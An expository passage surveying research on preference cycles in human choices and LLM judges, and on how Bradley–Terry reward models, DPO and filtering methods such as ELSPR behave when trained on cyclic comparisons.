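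The new study also found real cycles, but they were much less common. For the group with the likely £15, Birnbaum estimates that 51% of true patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's data were cycles in the more common direction. The estimate for the same cycle in the new data was 2%. Across the four groups, cycles in either direction made up an estimated 14% of patterns in the new data, compared with 44% in the earlier data. The new students saw a different display, with amounts in dollars instead of pounds. The number of cycles evidently depends on the people or the presentation, as well as on the options.

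### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times as well as choices. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times provide information about preference strength that choices alone do not.

Someone who chooses A over B 60% of the time may still prefer B on average, because they might prefer A slightly on most occasions and B very strongly on the others. Some of those strong preferences for B should show up as very fast choices. The method therefore establishes a preference for A if, at every possible time limit, the person has chosen A within the limit at least as often as B. Strong preferences for B are then never more common than equally strong preferences for A, so the average preference can't favour B.

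The argument doesn't require errors to be equal across pairs or symmetric within a pair. It also covers people whose rankings change, because each option still has one average score. If the method establishes every preference in a cycle, no set of average scores can explain them.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with simple lotteries. In one, 60 people judged 20 pairs 48 times each. In the other, 30 people judged 10 pairs 20 times each and had four seconds for each choice.

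| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with every preference established | 21% | 54% |
| Cycles among those loops | 19% | 14% |
| Cycles in majority choices, all loops | 21% | 15% |

The figures are averages over people, and some of the loops contain four or five lotteries. The cycle rates of 19% and 14% apply only to loops where the method could establish every preference, and the rate in the other loops is unknown. The proof concerns a person's true distribution of response times, but these experiments provide at most 48 decisions per pair, so some of the apparent cycles may come from chance. The method also depends on response speed reflecting strength of preference, which would fail if, for example, some options took longer to read.

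The most frequent cycles came from series of small trade-offs. People repeatedly accepted a little less money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much lower chance for much more money. Tversky's students did the reverse, choosing more money in the small steps and the better chance in the large one. Both patterns can occur when people apply different rules to small and large differences.

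### From gambles to language model responses

The experiments support the view that some people have real preference cycles. The best evidence is the repeated cycles, especially in Birnbaum's two most consistent cases, because random errors would rarely produce the same cycle repeatedly. How common real cycles are is much less certain, because the highest rates come from options that researchers designed to produce cycles, and the same lotteries gave very different rates in two groups of students.

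Language model responses may produce fewer cycles than these lotteries. The responses aren't chosen so that their strengths offset each other, and many pairs differ clearly in quality. The lotteries also showed people a few attributes, usually as numbers, which made it easy to compare one attribute at a time. Someone reading two long answers may form a general impression of each instead, which makes cycles less likely.

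Other differences between responses and lotteries could make cycles more common. Responses vary in more ways, and a rater can judge by accuracy in one pair and by tone in the next. Amidei warns that a cycle in judgments of overall quality may reflect this change of criterion rather than carelessness, and considers the transitivity check less suitable for criteria this broad. But a change of criterion is one of the things to look for when studying whether overall preferences cycle.

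Repeated choices also give a less dependable estimate of random error for text than for lotteries. Readers are more likely to remember a distinctive answer than a pair of probabilities, and remembering it makes their choices look more reliable than they are. Tversky addressed this by mixing in unrelated pairs, which would help here but add a lot of reading.

A direct test would have each rater compare all three pairs from a group of three responses twice in one session, with other comparisons in between. This would give an error rate for each pair and show whether raters repeat their cycles. If errors alone produce cycles 16% of the time, detecting a true rate of 21% with 80% probability would take roughly 500 groups, or 3,000 judgments. Repeating some of the groups on another day would show whether the cycles last.

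## Cycles measured in language model preference data

Detecting a circular triad requires one rater's separate judgments of all three pairs among three responses, which few human datasets contain. Most published cycle rates therefore come from LLM judges, which can compare every pair at little cost.

### What human datasets can show

On the website Chatbot Arena, each vote compares two anonymous models' responses to the user's own prompt, so the votes cannot contain a circular triad among responses. They can still contain a cycle among models, even if the responses to each prompt have a consistent order. The prompts then correspond to the voters in a Condorcet cycle.

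The preferences in SHP-2, a dataset of 4.8 million responses from Reddit and Stack Exchange, come from votes on comments. According to Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A came later but has a higher score. This rule can't produce a cycle, because every comment in the cycle would have to be later than the next one. Jahan and colleagues combined long-form questions from SHP-2, Chatbot Arena and a smaller dataset into 1.3 million comparisons covering 300,000 questions. There are more than four comparisons per question, but nearly all the comparisons come from SHP-2.

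Having many raters isn't enough to detect preference cycles. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), several people compared each pair of responses, and 25 people rated each response from 1 to 5. These data show how much people disagree, but one person's ratings can't show a cycle because they always give a consistent order. Pairwise percentages can reveal a cycle only if the compared pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A.

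There seems to be no published figure for how often individual people have cyclic preferences among assistant responses. The nearest figure is for summaries. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew random sets of five summaries from 14,800 human comparisons in the Summarize from Feedback dataset and found no cycle in 98.4% of the sets.

That figure is weak evidence about people's preferences, because most sets lack many of their ten possible comparisons, and a missing comparison can't complete a cycle. Another result from the same study shows how sparse the data are. When Liu, Guo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, 87.6% of the sets still had no cycle. If every set had started with all ten comparisons and a consistent ranking, only about 55% would have had no cycle after that many flips.

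The 98.4% is also higher than we would expect from independent judgments. If all the cycles came from independent errors that were equally likely in every comparison, the two percentages would imply an error rate of about 1%. People's repeated choices between assistant responses suggest a rate nearer 20%, so the comparisons within a set were probably not independent. The 98.4% also doesn't separate one person's comparisons from another's.

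Estimates of human error are scarce too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that in most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They found an exception in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and in 136 of 683 cases the same person's scores for very similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

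Some of these changes may occur because a rater weighs attributes differently on different occasions, which can produce cycles. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. This explanation is based on reading the exchange, and nobody asked the rater why the score changed.

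Researchers sometimes remove the comparisons in which cycles are most likely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested reward models only on choices that people had marked "much better", because people often reversed their weaker preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but discards many close trade-offs.

### An LLM judge on AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used AlpacaEval, a test of 805 varied instructions. Three models each wrote a response to every instruction, and each judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order. The researchers then averaged the judge's probabilities of choosing each response.

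They repeated this for four sets of three models. The table gives the share of instructions they counted as non-transitive, first with a category for ties and then without one.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, others close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
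| Top two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The main results report larger figures, but most of the cases they count are not cycles. Xu and colleagues recorded a tie when the averaged probability was between 47.5% and 52.5%, and they counted patterns such as A beating B while both tie with C. A judge with one fixed score per response could produce this pattern by treating small score gaps as ties. The "cycles only" columns are therefore the relevant ones here.

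The choice of column also changes the comparison between judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about four times as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo when ties are counted, but without ties the two judges have nearly the same number of cycles, 42 and 43 respectively, in 3,220 groups of three responses.

GPT-3.5-Turbo still appears to be the worse judge. For over 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed its preference in at least one pair. Averaging the two orders gave probabilities near 50%, which explains the many ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as favoring long responses, determined the remaining preferences. A judge that always picked the longer response would have no cycles, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

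GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed 23 cycles when all three models being compared were close in quality, and two when they were far apart. Xu and colleagues found the same trend, with ties counted, across all possible sets of three from 20 models. Errors and real trade-offs are both more likely in close comparisons, so the trend doesn't show which of them causes the cycles.

A judge's sensitivity to the order of responses can create cycles by itself. If a judge always picks the response shown first and each pair appears in a random order, its choices are effectively random, and 25% of groups of three responses form a cycle on average. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the judgments from both orders instead of using one order at random reduced the number of non-transitive cases, including those with ties, by 17% to 44%.

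To check whether the order of the responses explained all the cycles, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions where the judge preferred the same response in both orders for all three pairs. Among the three closely matched models, 217 of the 805 instructions met this condition. Only one of these had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. The responses to the 217 instructions probably also differed more clearly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

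Xu and colleagues argue that the remaining cycles come from the judge's hidden criteria, which may work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are similar. This would be a case of trade-offs between attributes, but one cycle in 217 is very little evidence for it. They also gave the judge a fixed checklist of yes-or-no questions about the response, which should have reduced the number of cycles if shifting criteria were the main cause, but the number stayed at 23. Asking the judge to reason in writing before choosing made its preferences less dependent on order but raised the number of cycles to 47.

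Combining written reasoning with the checklist gave slightly better evidence for hidden criteria: five cycles among the 268 instructions on which order made no difference. But nobody checked whether the responses in those cycles had different strengths, or whether the cycles ran in the direction those strengths would predict.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often each one beats a fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of positions.

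These disagreements can occur without a cycle. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models, but no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fit the win rates. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo would then win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that beats another does at least as well as that model against any opponent. Ranking models by their win rates against a baseline would then give the same order for every baseline, apart from ties. If the rankings differ, the measured win rates violate this condition. Violations can occur without any cycle, and small ones are enough to swap models that are nearly equal.

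Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the dependence on a baseline. Together with a correction for response length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, four more of the 190 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. A cycle among models appeared when Xu and colleagues judged each pair only once, with the responses in random order, so some published cycles may disappear with more careful measurement.

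### Other measurements of LLM judges

Jahan and colleagues report higher rates for three more recent judges comparing long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dataset's human labels provide no comparable rate. Each model judged each comparison three times at temperature 0, which minimises randomness, and the majority verdict counted.

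The rates are hard to compare with others because Jahan and colleagues give no denominator. They also exclude some sets of three answers as untestable. For example, if the judge prefers B to both A and C, comparing A with C can't complete a cycle.

Leaving out such sets raises the measured cycle rate. When three answers are ranked consistently, the answer that appears in both of the first two comparisons ranks first one time in three. Excluding only the sets where it ranks first would raise true rates of about 3%, 8% and 11% to the published ones. If sets where the shared answer loses twice are also excluded, the true rates are lower still.

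In the same study, Jahan and colleagues scored each answer on nine qualities, including coherence, completeness, conciseness and factuality, and fitted fixed weights to the differences between answers. This weighted sum predicted 68% of the human choices, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. It can't produce cycles, but it did about as well as judges that had them. The choices it failed to predict could reflect human error, qualities missing from the list, or trade-offs that a weighted sum can't capture. The study doesn't connect the qualities to the cycles.

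Cycles also occur in tasks with no obvious trade-off. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked ten language models which of two events in a story came first, and which of two summaries was more coherent. They then checked sets of five items for cycles.

| Task | Sets with a cycle, direct answers | Sets with a cycle, written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 3% to 14% | 16% to 60% |
| Coherence of summaries | 4% to 18% | 18% to 57% |

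These figures are for sets of five, each of which contains ten groups of three, so they are higher than rates for circular triads. If a coin flip decided each comparison, 88% of sets would contain a cycle.

Written reasoning increased the number of cycles for all ten models on both tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to apply different standards to different comparisons. That is plausible when models judge coherence, but judging the order of events leaves much less room for different standards, and cycles increased just as much on that task. A simpler explanation for both increases is that reasoning makes the models' answers more random. Models that gave the same answer more often when asked repeatedly also had fewer cycles, which supports this explanation.

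Pokharel and colleagues had language models compare people rather than responses. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, based on 35 to 54 questionnaire answers. They also judged which of two emergency patients was the more urgent case, based on vital signs and other details. The published coefficients of consistency imply that about 1.8% to 5.2% of groups of three were circular triads.

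The model with the fewest circular judgments within a run did not produce the most stable rankings between runs. For 698 families, Llama's judgments were circular in 3.3% of groups of three and Qwen's in 5.2%. But when Pokharel and colleagues ran the procedure twice and turned each set of judgments into a ranking, 6.0% of Llama's pairs changed order, compared with 3.5% of Qwen's. Qwen's rankings were also the most stable on the other three tasks, though the difference was negligible for the emergency patients.

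Each run used a new random 40% of the pairs, so the study can't show that Qwen repeats the same cycles while Llama makes random errors. The stability of a final ranking also depends on how many comparisons go into it. Having each model judge the same three pairs repeatedly would show directly whether its cycles recur.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triads stays about the same as the number of candidates grows, whereas it falls quickly in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. However, they varied the number of candidates by drawing random subsets from the same data. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full data, whatever causes them, so this result is not evidence against a Bradley–Terry model.

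The records contain many attributes that could favor different responses. Neither the prompts nor the analysis varied these attributes, so their role in the cycles is unknown.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to rule out random error more directly. They asked seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters to make forced choices in four tasks:

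- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, based on an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders, under four versions of the prompt. Each option had a random letter as its label, so that a bias toward a particular letter would not favour one item.

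The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues first sorted the items by their average win rate against the others. For every group of three in that order, they measured how far the probability of preferring the first item to the third fell short of what the condition requires. For example, if a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C only 60%, the last figure is 20 percentage points short of the required 80%.

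Limited data produce some shortfalls even when the condition holds. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues assumed that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and never falls as the gap grows. They fitted a curve to the data under this assumption and used it to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of judgments.

The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in all 27 reported combinations of model and task. Repeating the test separately for each prompt and order ruled out both as explanations. All the differences were statistically significant, but they varied greatly in size. The average excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

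An excess shortfall can occur without a cycle, as in the example above, where A still beats C, so it does not measure how often cycles occur. But some of the violations are cycles. In the Moral Machine task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices. The test rules out only models in which each item has one score, with the same kind of independent noise added to each. A single fixed ranking could still violate strong stochastic transitivity, and even produce cycles, if some pairs are especially hard to compare. The simulation also relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

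### A mixture of orderings

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings, like the professor whose preferred meeting place depends on the day. Their statistical model first picks ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then chooses at random, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own scores:

P(A ≻ B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))].

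The model allows up to five orderings, and the fit determines how much weight each one gets. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The table compares this number with the excess shortfall for some of the combinations.

| Model and task | Excess shortfall, in percentage points | Effective number of orderings |
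|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Moral Machine | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, populations | 0.02 | 1.1 |

To check whether the extra orderings were useful, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as single-ordering models in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

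But a mixture doesn't explain all the excess shortfalls the test detected. In eight of the combinations with an excess, the fitted model used only one ordering. These include OLMo's choices about half-lives, which have one of the largest excesses. The excesses in these eight must have another cause, such as pairs that differ in difficulty or a rule that compares attributes.

Better predictions also don't prove that a model switches between orderings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture of orderings, and that they can't independently check the orderings they infer. Four of the fits had numerical problems. The method reliably recovered up to four orderings from simulated data, but not five, so the estimate of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain.

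Checking whether the percentages around a loop add up to more than 200% would be a stronger test, because a total clearly above that limit would rule out any mixture of this kind.

### What the factual tasks add

Language models violate strong stochastic transitivity even when they compare cities by population or isotopes by half-life, where each comparison involves a single quantity and there are no attributes to trade off. For five of the six models with results on both half-lives and jokes, the excess of violations was larger for half-lives.

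Chawla and colleagues trace some of the failures to confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1's main ordering places it 41st of the 50 cities, while two other orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third. Among groups of three cities that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

Trade-offs are most likely to play a role in the Moral Machine task, because the people being compared differ in age, profession, sex and whether they are crossing legally. This task produced the largest excess for six of the seven models. The orderings can also look like different priorities. In the human data for the same task, one ordering with 59% of the weight favors children and pregnant women, and another with 26% favors doctors and executives. These data pool answers from many people, so the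 orderings may simply belong to different groups.

Chawla and colleagues, citing Tversky, list comparison on several attributes as one possible cause of cycles, but they study mixtures instead. Their results therefore suggest that trade-offs could contribute to the failures, although the factual tasks show that the failures can occur without trade-offs.

### One utility function or several

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that language models develop increasingly coherent values as they improve. They asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and fitted a single utility function to each model's choices. The functions fitted the choices of more capable models better.

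The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues measure how well one utility function describes the choices, and a description can be good without being exact. Chawla and colleagues test for any departure beyond chance, so with enough judgments even a tiny departure becomes statistically significant. For example, Qwen 3.6's choices about populations fail this test, even though one ordering describes them almost perfectly.

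Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility varies randomly around an average. Chawla and colleagues treat such models as satisfying strong stochastic transitivity, but this is only guaranteed if every option has the same amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and their noise has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The model picks A over B almost every time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C only 69% of the time. These preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single utility function and contain no cycle.

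Chawla and colleagues' results partly agree with the trend towards coherence. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B's choices fit one ordering, while those of the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B need about two. But coherence evidently depends on the question as well as the model, since Qwen 3.6, the largest of the seven models, has one of the highest excesses on the Moral Machine but the lowest on populations.

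Neither study compares assistant responses, which have many more attributes than a city or a short description of an outcome. The judges in the other studies are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current judges may produce cycles less often than those studies report.

### Checking whether trade-offs cause the cycles

Researchers could test the role of attributes by writing three responses that follow the pattern in the side-effects example, each best on a different one of accuracy, completeness and concision. If a judge uses the majority-of-attributes rule, most of its cycles should run in the predicted direction. Rewriting the responses to equal length, with the other attributes unchanged, should remove the cycle or leave ties.

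Researchers could test the majority-of-attributes rule with less work by using existing judgments. Jahan and colleagues already have tools for scoring answers on nine qualities, which could be applied to the answers in each cycle. If the rule holds, cycles should occur mainly where the nine scores also produce a cycle in the same direction. Judging each pair in the observed cycles again, in both orders, would show which cycles persist.

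## What a scalar reward model learns from cyclic comparisons

A scalar reward model trained on cyclic comparisons still gives every response a score, even though no set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle. These scores depend on which pairs the raters compared and how often, as well as on what the raters prefer.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Suppose also that data is unlimited and the model can give each response any score, so the cycle is the only obstacle to a good fit.

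### Matching average win rates

A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, so it wins 55% overall if raters compare all three pairs equally often. C also wins 55% overall, from 70% against A and 40% against B, while B wins 40%. A Bradley–Terry model, whose predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, reproduces these averages by giving A and C the same score and B a score 0.41 lower.

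| Comparison | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% |

The model picks the wrong winner between B and C, has no preference between C and A, and understates A's lead over B.

The averages match because, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the model predicted too few wins for a response, raising that response's score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove this equality in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for comparisons in which both responses come independently from the same distribution. Individual predictions can still be wrong if their errors cancel. Here the model's predicted win rate for A is 20 points too low against B and 20 points too high against C.

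When three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, each response's average win rate is 50%, so all three get the same score. The model would learn the same scores from raters who had no preference.

### Missing pairs change the ranking

If the dataset lacks one of the three pairs, Bradley–Terry fits the other two exactly and infers the third.

| Missing pair | Learned order | Prediction for the missing pair | True probability |
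|---|---|---|---|
| C–A | A, B, C | A over C, 86% | 30% |
| A–B | B, C, A | B over A, 78% | 20% |
| B–C | C, A, B | C over B, 90% | 40% |

Without the C–A comparisons, for example, the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so the model gives A odds of 6 to 1 over C, or a probability of 86%. Each response comes first in one of the three datasets, although the raters' preferences are the same in all of them. The training data would not reveal the problem, because the model fits every pair in the data.

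Smaller imbalances in the number of comparisons also affect the model's predictions. In a loop of three, halving the comparisons for one pair makes the model's error on that pair twice its error on each of the others. With half as many C–A comparisons as A–B or B–C, the model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Even slightly fewer C–A comparisons than the others would break the tie in A's favour, and slightly more would break it in C's.

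Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training minimises the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores fits the true probabilities exactly, the weights don't matter, because every divergence can reach zero. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

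The way developers build the pairs can also hide a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry always fits data in which the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, as when one model writes all the "good" responses and another writes all the "bad" ones. We therefore can't infer from a good fit to such data whether people's preferences would form a cycle.

### The two-thirds ceiling

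Any ranking of three responses contradicts at least one preference in a cycle among them, so a scalar reward model can predict at most two of the three preferences correctly. If 10% of the pairs in a test set came from separate three-response cycles, the model's accuracy on the whole set could be at most 96.7%.

A Bradley–Terry model may not reach the two-thirds ceiling. When the three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, the model fits best by giving all three responses the same score, so chance decides their order. Three of the six possible orders agree with two of the preferences and the other three agree with only one, so accuracy averages 50%. Consistent with this, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bradley–Terry reward models did about as well as random guessing on a dataset of cyclic preferences.

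When the preferences in a cycle differ in strength, the best ranking contradicts only the weakest one. In the main example, the weakest preference is B over C, so the best ranking is C, A, B. This ranking agrees with 63% of individual judgments, compared with 70% for a model that could predict the majority choice in every pair. Bradley–Terry ties A and C instead of ranking C above A.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) present a fast way to find the ranking that makes the observed preferences most probable in *Close and Sort*. The method is exact when two numbers per response can reproduce all the log-odds, as they always can for three responses. They tested it on language model judges' verdicts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, with seven AI systems at a time. When the verdicts contained a cycle, the method fell short of the most probable ranking by 44% less than ranking by average win rate did. The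 method is designed to reduce this shortfall, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer its rankings.

### Borda counts and hidden differences between raters

A response's average win rate against a random alternative is called its Borda count, after an 18th-century voting method. When each rater ranks all the responses, the Borda count orders them the same way as the points for first, second and third choices described earlier.

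*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. Against a fixed set of alternatives, a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. Since each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average, the response with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

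This result requires even coverage of the pairs. In the dataset without C–A comparisons, B and C both win 40% of the time, but B gets a higher score than C because half of B's comparisons were against A, which beat B easily.

The theorem also covers what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which attribute they had in mind. The Condorcet cycle described earlier, with one rater each for accuracy, completeness and concision, is an example. The reward model is fit only to the pooled percentages, which form an even cycle, so it gives all three responses the same score.

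Pooling comparisons also discards information about how strongly raters feel. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Hearing about the grant matters a great deal to a minority of users, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they omit it. Even unlimited comparisons would not always reveal which response has the higher average value.

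Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on real data in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, and a model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both fell in between, at 25.1%. They didn't measure cycles, but their results show how one score per response averages over attributes that raters judged separately.

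Borda counts can give the wrong winner even without a cycle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that they may not select the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by a majority. Suppose response D beats both E and F 51% of the time, and E beats F 90% of the time. The ranking D, E, F agrees with every majority, but D's average win rate is 51% and E's is nearly 70%, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks E first.

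Some developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. D now comes first, with two wins. A, B and C win one each, so the model gives them equal scores and loses the information that A's lead over B was larger than B's lead over C.

### What happens to the policy

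The policy that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the response's reward. A small β therefore magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the original policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1. With balanced comparisons, the trained policy gives A and C almost 50% each and rarely gives B. With half as many C–A comparisons, it gives A 98% of the time, although raters prefer C to A 70% of the time.

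Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the original policy.

A small change in the mix of raters can also have a large effect on the policy. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of rater each have a firm preference about a different pair of responses and no preference about the other pairs, and together their preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises reward always gives one response if one type of rater is slightly rarer than the others, but always gives a different response if that type is slightly more common.

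The policy's output also affects the next reward model if developers collect new comparisons from it. The table shows the average win rates when both responses in each comparison come from the same policy. Two copies of the same response count as a tie.

| Policy's main response (80% of output) | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 27% | 65% | C |
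| B | 72% | 48% | 44% | A |
| C | 37% | 55% | 51% | B |

The response that beats the most common one always gets the highest score. If a developer repeatedly collected comparisons and retrained, the model's most common response could therefore change from A to C, then to B, and back to A. The three scores are equal only if A makes up one sixth of the output, B one third and C one half. Nash learning from human feedback, described later, finds this same mix as its equilibrium.

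Near-duplicates have the same effect, because they make one answer more common in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. In this example, even if every rater's preferences stay the same, adding a paraphrase of B to an evenly compared set puts A first, and adding a paraphrase of A puts C first.

### ELSPR: filtering a judge's training data

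One response to these problems is to remove cycles before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, do this for data used to train LLM judges. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 language models, and a smaller model learned from its verdicts. The method filters the verdicts for each question in four steps:

1. The teacher judges every pair in both orders. If it picks the same response both times, that response wins. Otherwise the pair is a tie.
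2. An algorithm finds groups of three or more responses in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any response to any other. It ignores groups in which every pair is a tie.
3. Within each group, the method counts how many responses each one beats or ties with. The response with the higher count now wins each pair, and equal counts make a tie.
4. The method keeps only the teacher's original judgments that agree with the revised results, which is about 80% of them.

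In the main experiment the teacher had to pick a winner every time, so its judgments could never agree with a revised tie. The three responses in an isolated circular triad have equal counts, so every pair becomes a revised tie and the filter deletes all six judgments comparing them, however clear each preference was.

Yu and colleagues then tested the judges on responses from seven other models.

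| Judge | Responses in non-transitive groups | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Small model trained on all judgments | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Small model trained on filtered judgments | 50.5% | 67.1% |

The figures in the middle column are much higher than the cycle rates in the previous section because they give the share of responses that belong to at least one non-transitive group, and ties can help form a group. Even without ties, if a judge ranks seven responses consistently but reverses the verdict between first and last place, all seven count as non-transitive, although only 5 of the 35 groups of three are circular. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would score about 96% on this measure.

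The filter makes the small model more consistent. Removing a random 20% of the judgments had little effect, so the improvement comes from which judgments the filter removes. But training on consistent examples should make a judge more consistent whether or not the deleted judgments were wrong.

Agreement with people is a better test, and it improves by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions. The filtered judge is far more consistent than its teacher but agrees with people slightly less often, so consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy.

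Yu and colleagues attribute the cycles to low-quality data, but they suggest two more specific explanations in their appendix. The judge may be unable to reliably distinguish responses of nearly equal quality, or it may be applying the majority-of-attributes rule to responses that trade off rigour, vividness and richness. In the second case, the deleted judgments may not be mistakes. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

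### Topological Consensus Rewards: breaking cycles during training

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove cycles while training the policy itself. They first measured how often LLM judges produce cycles, using sets of four candidate responses from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Between 5% and 9% of the sets contained at least one cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets. A judge with a consistent ranking and independent errors on 2% or 3% of comparisons would produce about as many cycles as these judges did.

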